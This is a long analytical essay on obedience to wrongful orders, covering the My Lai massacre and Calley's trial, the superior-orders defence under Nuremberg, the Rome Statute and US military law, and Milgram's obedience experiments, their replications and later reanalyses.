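# Moral disengagement and obedience in military operations, and what they imply for people who supervise automated systems

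## What is a wrongful order, and what must a soldier do with it?

Soldiers sometimes carry out an order and later judge that they did wrong. Lawyers have argued about such cases for centuries, and psychologists have studied them since the 1960s. More recently, the same questions have come up for people who approve a machine's recommendations. The social scientists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton coined the term *crime of obedience* for a wrongful act committed under orders or with the approval of an authority. One of the best documented is the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, in which American soldiers killed unarmed villagers in South Vietnam.

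### The killings at My Lai

The soldiers belonged to Captain Ernest Medina's C Company, part of a task force led by Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker. The company had lost men to snipers and mines every time it entered the area. On 15 March it held a memorial service for its dead, and right afterwards Medina briefed the men on the next day's assault.

Accounts differ on what Medina told his men. *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), the appeal judgment of the United States Court of Military Appeals, sets out both versions. Medina testified that he ordered the men to burn the huts, kill the livestock, close the wells and destroy the crops, and that when someone asked about killing women and children he answered no. Lieutenant William Calley, one of his platoon leaders, testified that the order was to kill every living thing. Other witnesses gave some support to each account. The Army's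 later Peers inquiry concluded that Medina had embellished Barker's orders and added an element of revenge. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, the men came away believing that only the enemy would be in the village, and Barker's orders had contained nothing about protecting noncombatants. The inquiry's formal findings, on the website Famous Trials, attribute the massacre primarily to "the nature of the orders".

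Calley's platoon met no fire from the village and found only unarmed people, whom the soldiers gathered into groups. Private First Class Paul Meadlo was guarding thirty to forty of them when Calley told him, "You know what to do," and left. When Calley came back and asked why they were not dead, Meadlo replied that he had not known Calley meant him to kill them. The two men then opened fire. Calley ordered a second group, between 75 and 100 people by Meadlo's estimate, into an irrigation ditch, and he and Meadlo shot them too. Calley also ordered Private First Class James Dursi to shoot, but Dursi refused. Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun.

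Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter low over the village that morning. According to Digital History's *Reports of the Incident*, he became alarmed at the "needless and unnecessary killings" and landed several times to help the inhabitants and try to stop the shooting. He also reported what he had seen. The Army then investigated and produced a two-page memo, described in the ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*, that attributed about 20 civilian deaths to artillery and gunships. The Peers inquiry found that at least 175 people, and possibly more than 400, had died.

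In March 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and of assaulting a small child with intent to murder. It sentenced him to life in confinement, and that August the commanding general at Fort Benning reduced the sentence to twenty years (*Calley v. Callaway*, 5th Cir. 1975). Calley went free after three and a half years. Another court-martial acquitted Medina.

Calley did not deny taking part. His main defence was that he had followed Medina's order. He testified that Medina also radioed him twice during the operation to ask about the delay, and told him to "waste them" after hearing about the detained villagers. Medina denied it. Calley said he obeyed because the Army had taught him to obey throughout his career.

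### Why armies need obedience, and why the law limits it

That last claim was true of almost every soldier, and the Army had reasons for it. The Calley judges quoted an American court's 1867 warning that if each subordinate could weigh the legality of each command, the camp would turn into a "debating school" and the moment for action would pass in argument. The same court also thought it unfair to punish a soldier both for obeying a bad order and for refusing a good one, since he usually knows less than his commander about the reasons for an order.

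Some jurists once treated soldiers as tools and blamed only the commander for violations committed under orders. Charles Garraway, who was in the British delegation that helped negotiate the modern rule, traces this history in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), starting from Lassa Oppenheim's 1906 treatise on international law. Oppenheim wrote there that members of a force who commit violations on their commanders' orders may not be punished.

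If an order transfers all responsibility upward, the laws of war bind only the few people who give orders, and a soldier shooting civilians on command has no legal reason to stop. The Army court that first reviewed Calley's conviction had a similar concern about a milder rule, under which the defence would depend only on what the accused himself believed. It reasoned that this would in practice remove the restraints on which the rules of war depend, and added that barbarism invites reprisals against one's own side. Calley's trial judge took a middle position, telling the jurors that soldiers must obey, but must also think about what they are told to do and respond "not as a machine, but as a person".

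### The international rule

A German court had reached that middle position by the early 1920s, when it tried members of a submarine crew for machine-gunning survivors after the sinking of the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. The judges held that a subordinate may assume an order is legal and has no duty to question it, except in the rare case where everybody, including the accused, knows beyond doubt that it is against the law. Killing defenceless people in lifeboats was such a case, so the men should have refused. The idea of the *manifestly unlawful order* developed from this exception. Such an order is one that a person of ordinary understanding would plainly see is illegal, so obeying it is no defence. The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann later compared the illegality to a black flag flying above the order.

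The Nuremberg Charter of 1945 was harsher. Under Article 8, a superior's order did not free anyone from responsibility, though judges could reduce the sentence. The drafters had the Nazi leadership in mind, and the Soviet delegate, Iona Nikitchenko, asked whether it was proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out orders. In its judgment, the tribunal qualified this rule, holding that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". The International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950) included this test in Principle IV, which states that an order does not relieve a person of responsibility provided he had a moral choice. The jurist Antonio Cassese, in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, points out that the General Assembly never formally adopted the Commission's wording, although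 most lawyers now regard the principles as customary law.

"Moral choice" fits the man who will be shot if he refuses. It is much less clear what it does for a man who could have refused but honestly thought the order lawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with him. A superior's order relieves a person of responsibility only if all three of these conditions hold:

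1. He was under a legal obligation to obey.
2. He did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

A defendant who fails any one condition loses the defence. The second paragraph of Article 33 makes every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence covers only war crimes. Dražen Erdemović took part in the execution of prisoners from Srebrenica. Garraway observes that the order was manifestly illegal and that Erdemović knew it was unlawful. He would therefore fail the second and third conditions and could plead only duress, as he did. Garraway thinks it unlikely that Article 33 would have changed the outcome of any case decided under the strict Nuremberg wording.

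Article 33 is a compromise between two camps, which Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German foreign ministry lawyer, describes in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*. One held that orders could never excuse an international crime, though duress or a relevant mistake might. The other, led by the United States, did not want soldiers to have to choose between obeying orders and obeying the law in the confusion of combat. The court first applied the article in the trial of a man who had served the armed group ruling Timbuktu. The judges held that only someone who *commits* a crime can use the defence, not someone who assists or contributes to it. Langmack objects, with some force, that this is the wrong way round, because a soldier who arranges logistics from a distant command centre may find it harder to tell what he is contributing to than a soldier at the scene.

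### The American rule and the soldier's dilemma

American military law has one rule for a soldier who refuses an order and another for a soldier who obeys an order and then faces a charge. The two are easy to confuse. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, reprints both.

A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his peril. This inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence under Rule 916(d) of the court-martial rules unless he knew that the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on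 the shipwrecked, but they are not required to screen orders for questionable points of law.

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | Disobedience: for defying a superior commissioned officer, up to five years' confinement, or death in wartime |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | He has a defence, unless he knew | No crime, if the military judge later agrees that the order was unlawful |
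| Manifestly unlawful | He answers for the crime he committed | No crime |

The top and bottom rows are clear enough, but in the middle row the incentives strongly favour obeying. A soldier who honestly doubts that an order is legal is safe if he obeys it, as long as it was not obviously illegal. If he refuses, he can be convicted if a judge decides months later that the order was lawful, even if he sincerely believed it was not. Michael New, who refused to wear United Nations insignia, lost on this point. In *Huet-Vaughn* (1995), the highest military appeals court confined the duty to disobey to acts that are crimes beyond any rational doubt. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley*, written after the verdict, noted that soldiers who claimed at court-martial that an order had been illegal rarely succeeded.

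Most troubling orders belong in that middle row, as Maurer (2026) argues in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*. Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, was writing during the dispute over American strikes on suspected drug boats. He points out that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, and that obeying one is not an offence in itself, so prosecutors must charge the underlying crime. Drawing on his own service, he suggests that a soldier is least likely to question an order when the person giving it far outranks him, when the task is routine, and when he trusts that his superior has taken legal advice. He admits that nobody has tested this hunch.

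Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that the standard of ordinary understanding was too strict, and that the court should convict only if the order's illegality would have been plain even to someone of the "commonest understanding". Judge Quinn thought the difference could not have mattered when the order was to kill infants and unarmed people in custody. Judge Duncan also upheld the conviction, but conceded that any objective test can be unjust to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience". Chief Judge Darden dissented. He wanted jurors to ask whether almost every member of the armed forces would have recognised the illegality at once, and whether this accused, given his age, rank, intelligence and training, should have done so. All three judges accepted that obedience has limits as a defence, but they disagreed about how much allowance to make for a soldier's low intelligence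 or fear.

### Knowing, doubting and judging later

Although the legal test concerns a hypothetical ordinary person, the psychology of obedience depends a good deal on what the actual soldier thought at the time.

Some people know that an act is wrong while they are doing it. Erdemović did, and so did the submarine crew, if the German court was right. Fear may explain why Erdemović acted against his own judgement, but it can't explain every case, because many soldiers have done such things when their own lives weren't threatened. These cases are legally the simplest, because under both the American rule and Article 33, a soldier who knew an order was unlawful can't use it as a defence.

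Other soldiers suspect that something is wrong but have no time to think, or suppose that somebody above them has checked. Because orders are presumed lawful, these soldiers have permission to stop worrying. Maurer's three influences are guesses about how they settle their doubt in favour of going ahead. At trial, a soldier's doubt is not enough to convict him, because the jurors ask what an ordinary person would have known.

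Others judge the act wrong only afterwards. Calley may be an example, since he apologised publicly much later, according to the University of Northern Iowa's *My Lai* research guide. But a late apology does not prove that he failed to see in 1968 that the act was wrong. At his trial he admitted knowing that prisoners were to be treated with respect, and that the normal practice was to question villagers, release those who could account for themselves and evacuate the suspects. The verdict does not settle the question, because the jurors gave no reasons. They may have decided that Medina never gave the order, or they may have believed Calley about the order and concluded that he knew it was illegal, or that anyone would have known.

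Nearly everything known about what soldiers thought during an atrocity comes from what they said later, often when prosecution was possible. The difference between knowing at the time that an act was wrong and judging it so later is therefore much easier to define than to establish for a particular soldier. In testimony that PBS used in a film about My Lai, for example, a witness recalled that seeing people lined up and shot "sort of reminded me of newsreels of Hitler". He may have thought so on the day, or the comparison may have come to him once he was safely home and investigators were asking questions.

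### Explaining is not excusing

To *justify* an act is to show that it was right. To *excuse* it is to accept that it was wrong but hold that the person does not deserve blame. Vallini (2026) argues in *Guidance orders, coercive orders* that orders never justify a crime but can excuse one within limits, chiefly when the soldier was mistaken about the facts or the law, or was under duress. Vallini would add a defence based on instinctive obedience. An *explanation* only tells us why someone acted as he did, and every act has one, including the acts of people who are plainly guilty.

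So a finding that most people would have obeyed in some situation does not excuse those who did, but it may show where prevention should start. The legal scholar Martha Minow (2007) considered the superior-orders defence alongside Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and research on conformity, and concluded that ordinary soldiers are not well placed to prevent atrocity. One can accept her conclusion, put most of the effort at prevention into commanders and training, and still hold the soldier who fired responsible.

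Darden came closest to treating psychology as an excuse. He complained that the American standard lets courts punish men whose training has inclined them to comply eagerly or never to challenge a superior. This is an uncomfortable point, because the Army trained them. But Dursi and Maples, who were in the same company as Meadlo and stood at the same ditch, refused. Their example shows that refusal was possible there, though not how hard it was for Meadlo.

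## How many people obey an order to hurt someone, and what changes the number?

Dursi and Maples refused orders at My Lai and Meadlo obeyed, but we can't tell from one massacre how common each response would be or what would have led more men to refuse. Finding out requires giving many people the same order and changing one circumstance at a time. The psychologist Stanley Milgram did this with fake electric shocks at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, and most later arguments about obedience start from his results.

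### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first experiment. Milgram recruited forty men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, for what he said was a study of memory and learning. He paid each man $4.50 and told him he could keep the money whatever happened after he arrived.

Each participant met two men. One was a high school biology teacher who played the experimenter, with a stern manner and a grey technician's coat. The other was a 47-year-old accountant working for Milgram, who posed as a fellow volunteer. The participant and the accountant drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that role. The experimenter took both men into an adjoining room, strapped the learner into a chair and attached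 an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

The teacher then sat down at a shock generator with thirty switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The teacher received a real 45-volt shock on his own wrist as a sample. He then read out word pairs and tested the learner's memory of them. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and press the switch, going one level higher each time. The learner received no shocks, and his answers were scripted, with about three wrong for every right one.

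At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and after that made no sound. In most later versions he also protested aloud, and at 150 volts he demanded for the first time to be let out. Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in order:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
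2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The experimenter had no means of punishing him.

Of the forty men, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts, the maximum. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men refused to go beyond 300, and nine more stopped between 315 and 375. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted that at most three people in a hundred would reach 450 volts. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that a group of psychiatrists expected only about one in a thousand to do so.

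Few of the men were calm or indifferent about giving the shocks. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to halt one session when a man's laughter became a violent seizure. An observer described a businessman who arrived smiling and was close to collapse within twenty minutes. He muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but continued to the end.

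### What changed the rate

The famous 65% figure describes only forty of the more than 700 people Milgram tested, as the Australian writer Gina Perry pointed out in WFAE's *Taking A Closer Look At Milgram's Shocking Obedience Study* (2013). Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the count for each version against his handwritten summary sheets in the Yale archive. The table covers eleven of the versions.

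| Version | Reached 450 volts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) | The starting point |
| Learner protests aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | Hearing the victim object |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) | Seeing the victim |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | Touching the victim |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) | A personal tie to the victim |
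| Experimenter leaves but is available by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | The authority's presence |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 (20%) | Agreement among authorities |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) | The example of peers |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | The order itself |
| All the teachers are women | 26 of 40 (65%) | The teacher's sex |
| A dingy office in Bridgeport replaces Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | The institution's prestige |

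When the men could choose the shock level themselves, only one in forty used the top switch. This is strong evidence that the men who obeyed orders were not using the experiment as an excuse to enjoy hurting someone. In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to continue, and all twenty teachers stopped.

Fewer people obeyed when the victim was nearer. In an unpublished pilot study, described in Scientific American, the learner gave no sign of distress, and almost every teacher went to 450 volts. The rate fell steadily as the teacher could hear, then see, then touch the man he was supposedly hurting.

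People were more likely to obey when the experimenter was nearby. When he left the room and gave the same orders by telephone, most people stopped.

The two fellow teachers who refused were also working for Milgram. Their refusal may have made such a difference because the situation was unfamiliar. Milgram observed that people had few standards for judging what a psychologist may ask of them, and that a man alone in the laboratory had nobody to discuss it with. A participant who saw two others refuse learned that they thought the shocks were wrong and that he could refuse too.

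The groups were small, so comparisons between single rows of the table need some care. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 0.075 for a rate of 65% among forty people, so the usual 95% range around Milgram's result runs from about 50% to 80%. Two of his versions differed only in the actors who played the experimenter and the learner, and the rates were 65% and 50%. A gap of fifteen points can arise from chance or from an actor's manner, but a drop from 62.5% to 10% is much too large for that.

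Because the groups were small, Haslam and his co-authors pooled 21 of the versions. They left out the two in which a teacher would have had to defy the experimenter to reach 450 volts. Of the 740 people in the pooled versions, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each of fourteen features shifted the odds of full obedience, holding the others constant. Eight had a reliable effect. The strongest was whether the experimenter explicitly ordered the teacher to raise the level, followed by whether peers refused and how close the victim was.

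Some well-known features turned out not to matter. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting, although textbooks often cite the drop in Bridgeport as proof that prestige increases obedience. Obedience was no lower when the learner mentioned a heart condition at the start, and women obeyed about as often as men. With the other features held constant, people obeyed slightly more when a fellow participant was in charge instead of a researcher. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this odd result is a statistical artefact, since some features nearly always occurred together.

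They also found that the features tying the teacher to the experimenter predicted obedience about as well as those tying him to the learner. An explanation based only on authority therefore leaves out about half of what changed the obedience rate.

### Did the participants believe the shocks were real?

All these figures mean less if the participants saw through the deception, and Perry and three colleagues have argued that many did. They build on an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the sessions, which PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) summarises. Most of the obedient participants in those recordings justified continuing by saying they had not believed the learner was being harmed. Perry argues that participants who found the scene convincing were more inclined to stop than those who doubted it. If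 she is right, the obedience rates overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

Other researchers, writing in Scientific American, reanalysed Milgram's data and concluded the opposite. When Milgram revealed the deception and asked participants whether they had believed the shocks were real, they overwhelmingly said yes. The researchers ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so upset. Milgram had also asked the men in his first experiment to rate the pain of the last few shocks on a 14-point scale, and the average answer was 13.42. He asked this before telling them the truth, so they weren't yet defending themselves against the discovery that they had been fooled.

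Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "not really being harmed". It could mean that a man thought the machine was a fake, or that he believed the experimenter's assurance about tissue damage and assumed Yale would not let anyone get hurt. In the second case he was still deceived, and his obedience is what Milgram wanted to study. He resembles a soldier who supposes that somebody above him has checked the order. A man who has just gone to 450 volts also has an obvious motive to say he never believed the shocks were real.

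Participants' doubt that the shocks were real may still explain some of the variation. Pain is more convincing when the victim is sitting a few feet away, so nearness could have reduced obedience partly by making participants believe the shocks were real. But doubt poorly explains why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room, since his absence did not make the learner's cries more believable. Doubt probably raised the obedience rates by an unknown amount without producing the whole pattern.

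### What happened on the tapes

Milgram recorded nearly all his sessions, and researchers have been listening to the recordings in recent years. According to Perry (2019), work in the Yale archive has revealed unstandardised procedures, unreported data and misrepresented results. Researchers found that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods to persuade a reluctant teacher, so some people faced more pressure than Milgram's published method suggests. That weakens any exact comparison between versions, because nobody knows whether the experimenter pressed equally hard in each.

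The experimenter doesn't seem to have bullied people. In *'Please continue'*, the psychologist David Kaposi concluded from the tapes that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude, and that his smallest remarks had the most power over them. A 2016 study of 117 recordings found that the people who went to 450 volts had tried to resist along the way, as had those who eventually defied him. Dolan (2016) covers the study in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience*.

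Kaposi and David Sumeghy published the most surprising reanalysis in 2026. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes how they checked 136 recordings for something earlier researchers had taken for granted, namely whether obedient participants did what the experimenter had told them to do. The instructions set out five steps for every shock:

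1. Read the question.
2. Judge the answer.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

None of the fully obedient participants followed every step of the procedure throughout. They always pressed the switch, but on average they skipped another step or did it improperly in 48.4% of the sequences. Among participants who eventually refused, the figure was 30.6% before they stopped giving shocks.

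The obedient participants' most frequent lapse was to read the next question while the learner was screaming, which meant he couldn't hear it and was bound to fail. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins cites figures from the paper showing that obedient participants talked over the learner in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with 9.4% for those who later refused. Session length can't fully explain this difference, because the obedient group talked over him more often at every protest. But obedient sessions did last longer, and violations became more common as the protests grew, which might by itself have raised the obedient group's average.

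Kaposi and Sumeghy infer that the memory experiment no longer served as a justification for the shocks. The experimenter rarely corrected these lapses, and in their view his silence helped trap people in a situation where the only remaining rule was to keep pressing the switch. This inference goes beyond their evidence, as they partly concede, because a recording contains no direct evidence of motive. People may have rushed because they were frightened and wanted it to be over, or because talking drowned out the screams. It is clearer that "obedience" in Milgram's sense meant pressing the switch, and that people could do this to the end while neglecting the task that was supposed to justify it. This matters for the two main theories of why they obeyed, Milgram's *agentic state* and the rival *engaged followership*.

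### The ethics of the deception, and the replications

Milgram deceived participants about the study's purpose, put many of them under extreme strain and told those who wanted to leave to go on. Yale did not require informed consent at the time, although participants signed a waiver. Milgram wrote in 1963 that after each session he arranged a friendly reconciliation between the participant and the learner and tried to reduce any tension. Historians working in the archive have since questioned how full that debriefing was.

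The version that paired friends or relatives was perhaps the hardest on participants. According to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, each pair drew lots for real, and the teacher watched the experimenter put the learner in the chair. Milgram then secretly set the learner free. About 200 people took part in an unpublished replication at La Trobe University in Melbourne in 1973 and 1974. Brannigan, one of Perry's co-authors, writes that several of them were still suffering decades later.

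Milgram's defenders can reply that his results were important and that he couldn't have got them by asking people what they would do, as the students' predictions show. That is a fair argument for running the first experiment, but a much weaker one for putting hundreds more people through it once the strain was obvious.

Ethical limits have shaped every later attempt. In 2009 the American psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his participants at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be released. Acento's *Las lecciones del estudio Milgram, el perturbador experimento sobre la obediencia ciega* reports that 70% obeyed to that point, with no important difference between men and women. This figure isn't comparable with Milgram's 65%, which is the share who went to 450 volts. The comparable figure from Milgram is 82.5%, according to the popular retelling in The Artful Parent's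 *In 1961 40 ordinary people were asked by a man*, so Burger's rate was somewhat lower. Tomasz Grzyb and his colleagues also used a reduced top level in a 2015 Polish replication, and 90% of participants obeyed to the end. These studies make it hard to argue that people have stopped obeying since the 1960s, but they don't show how many would go to 450 volts today.

Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock treatment*, tried to get past the limit by restaging the experiment, up to the maximum shock, as an immersive drama. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who pooled Milgram's data.) Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, note that Milgram's "teacher" mostly tested the learner. They found that obedience can be lower when the participant has first taught the learner something.

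In the experiments described in *Just Following Orders*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar used no deception. Two volunteers took turns as agent and victim, and the agent earned about five euro cents for each real shock, set at the threshold of pain, that they gave the victim. By Caspar's count, participants refused about 1,340 of some 45,000 orders to give a shock over eight years, or 3%. Only about 54 of 1,500 people ever refused one. Disbelief can't explain these results, because the shock made the victim's hand twitch visibly.

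The harm was far smaller than in Milgram's scenario, though, and the victim had agreed to it. *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, Lawfare's review of the book, adds that participants may have been trying to help a young experimenter get her results, and that giving shocks may seem fair to someone who also receives them. Caspar's 97% is good evidence that people will cause mild pain on request when everyone has consented, but it would be a poor estimate of how many would shoot a prisoner.

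### Why there is no fixed share of people who obey

Obedience rates in Milgram's experiments ranged from 2.5% to 72.5%, even excluding a version in which somebody else pressed the switch. The pooled figure of 43.6% is an average over the versions he happened to run. It would have been lower if he had tested more groups in which peers refused, even with no difference in human nature.

Circumstances don't fully explain obedience either. In most versions of the experiment, some people obeyed and others refused under the same conditions, and the features that Haslam and his co-authors coded left most of the variation between individuals unexplained. Fourteen men refused to finish the first experiment, and one man in forty used the top switch when he was free to choose a lower one.

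Nobody can therefore say in general what share of soldiers would carry out a wrongful order. We can expect more refusals from soldiers who can see the victims and have just watched a comrade refuse than from soldiers who are far from the victims and alone with an insistent superior. But we cannot estimate how many more from Milgram's percentages, because his participants were civilians who faced no penalty for leaving.

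## Does a person who obeys feel less responsible?

Milgram believed that his participants kept pressing the switches because they had stopped feeling responsible for the result. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher believe they kept going because they thought the experiment was worthwhile. The two explanations suggest different ways to prevent crimes of obedience. If Milgram is right, making people feel responsible for their actions should help. If Haslam and Reicher are right, many people who obey already feel responsible, and challenging their belief in the cause would work better.

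### Two explanations of obedience

According to Milgram, a person directs his own behaviour when he is autonomous. When he enters the *agentic state*, he sees himself as the instrument of another person's wishes, and responsibility passes to whoever gives the orders. Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski, who defend this theory in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, stress that such a person can know he is seriously hurting someone and suffer for it, yet be unable to bring himself to withdraw. The theory resembles the old legal doctrine that soldiers are tools and only their commander is to blame.

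Haslam and Reicher (2012) think people obey when they identify with an authority's cause and come to see the harmful act as a contribution to it. They call this alternative *engaged followership* in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. Milgram's participant listened to an experimenter, who represented science, and a learner, who represented the ordinary public, and what he did depended on which of them he identified with more. The idea grew out of the BBC Prison Study, in which Haslam and Reicher randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men acted as members of their group only to the extent that they identified with it.

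A committed follower knows what he is doing and may even want credit for it. One of Milgram's participants wrote afterwards, "I am happy to have been of service," and Haslam and Reicher count his statement among their best evidence. But Milgram had praised the participants' commitment to science when he debriefed them, so the man may have been repeating a flattering account of his behaviour that he had just heard.

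### Requests, appeals and commands

Milgram's four prods offer a way to compare the theories. Only the last one ("You have no other choice, you must go on") is unmistakably an order, while the second appeals to the needs of the experiment. In Jerry Burger's replication, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and none after the fourth. Burger, Girgis and Manning discussed this decline in 2011, and FORRT's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* treats it as a challenge to the idea of blind obedience. According to The Psychologist, Burger's team concluded that Milgram's results are less about obedience than about how readily people act out of character in some situations.

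A simpler explanation for the decline is that the experimenter always used the prods in the same order. Only people who had already balked three times heard the fourth, and they might have refused whatever he said next. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney tried to avoid this problem in 2014 with an online task in which each person received only one kind of prod. People persisted more when the prod appealed to science than when it was an order. Grzyb and Dolinski object that nobody in the online task hurt anyone or faced real pressure from an authority.

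They also have two replies about the original prods. The first is that a polite request from someone in authority can in effect be an order. The second is that the fourth prod may have provoked participants by breaking the promise, made at the start, that they could withdraw at any time. Both points are reasonable, but together they make Milgram's theory very hard to test with prods. If any request that works is counted as an order, and the broken promise is used to explain why an order failed, no pattern of responses to the prods could count against the agentic state.

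The other evidence for engaged followership is mixed. Haslam and colleagues describe a test in which observers read Milgram's accounts of the different versions of his experiment and estimated how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the observers expected more identification with the experimenter. The researchers admit that these estimates were made long after the event, since Milgram never measured identification. Grzyb and Dolinski point to a well-known version in which observers expected people to identify more with the learner, but most participants obeyed. That is a problem only for a crude form of the theory, because versions with more identification with the experimenter could still produce more obedience, even if participants identified more with the learner in all of them.

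Newer experiments have not settled whether people obey because they believe the cause is worthy. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told participants that a study would advance either neuroscience, which most people think of as typical science, or social science. The neuroscience group completed more trials in the first two studies, but not in the third. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test.

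Kaposi and Sumeghy's finding that obedient participants often talked over the learner's screams fits neither theory well. Talking over him ruined the memory test, which should have mattered both to someone committed to the science and to someone who saw himself as the experimenter's instrument. Dread of a confrontation may explain these people's behavior better. Milgram noticed that people feared seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Full obedience averaged about 11% in the versions where a participant could stop without such a clash, compared with 55% where he could not. A person who keeps going to avoid a confrontation need not believe in the cause or think that somebody else is responsible.

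### What participants said about responsibility

After the sessions, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering by percentage among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had refused to continue assigned most of it to themselves. Those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves.

The obedient participants placed some of the blame on the experimenter but took a large share themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who report these figures, suspect that the participants felt less responsible while they were at the machine and began to blame themselves afterwards. That may be true, but participants who had given 450 volts could just as easily have exaggerated the experimenter's share to protect themselves, and the percentages can't show which happened.

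Participants' other explanations varied. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, analysed what people said immediately after the sessions, and Grzyb and Dolinski conclude from this that identification with the experimenter can't have been the only reason for obeying. According to FORRT, concern for the victim in Burger's replication could make people reluctant without making them refuse, and a sense of personal responsibility played a crucial part in the decision to resist. This fits Milgram's theory fairly well, although the act of refusing may have led people to describe themselves as responsible afterwards.

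### Measuring the sense of agency by time

People have reasons not to be candid about blame, so Emilie Caspar and her colleagues looked for a way to measure the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing one's own action and its effects, without asking about blame. Earlier experiments had shown that people judge the delay between a key press and a tone as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move. Researchers call this shortening *temporal binding*, or intentional binding. If someone judges the delay as longer when following orders than when choosing freely, Caspar infers that orders weakened that person's sense of agency.

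Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman hears tones at real delays of 200, 500 and 800 milliseconds (ms), an average of 500. When she chooses freely, she estimates the delays at 150, 380 and 610, an average of 380. Under orders, she estimates 190, 450 and 710, an average of 450. She shortens the delay by 120 ms when free but by only 50 ms under orders, so the effect of the orders is 70 ms. She doesn't need to know that the study is about responsibility, and the result would be hard for her to fake.

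Caspar, Christensen and colleagues tested pairs of women students, one acting as agent and the other as victim, in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). In a group of 19, one key shocked the victim and earned the agent a small payment, while the other key did nothing. In another group of 39, the harmful key took five pence from the victim. A tone followed every press, and any shock came at the same moment as the tone. The experimenter looked away when the agent was free to choose. When giving orders, she stood beside the agent and told her which key to press on each of sixty trials.

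On average, these 58 women judged the delay at 370 ms when they chose freely and 437 ms when they followed orders. Whether they were under orders accounted for about 31% of the relevant variation in their estimates (partial eta squared = 0.31), a large effect. The effect appeared whether the stakes were money or pain, and also when the women were ordered to do no harm, so the cause seems to have been working under instructions in general.

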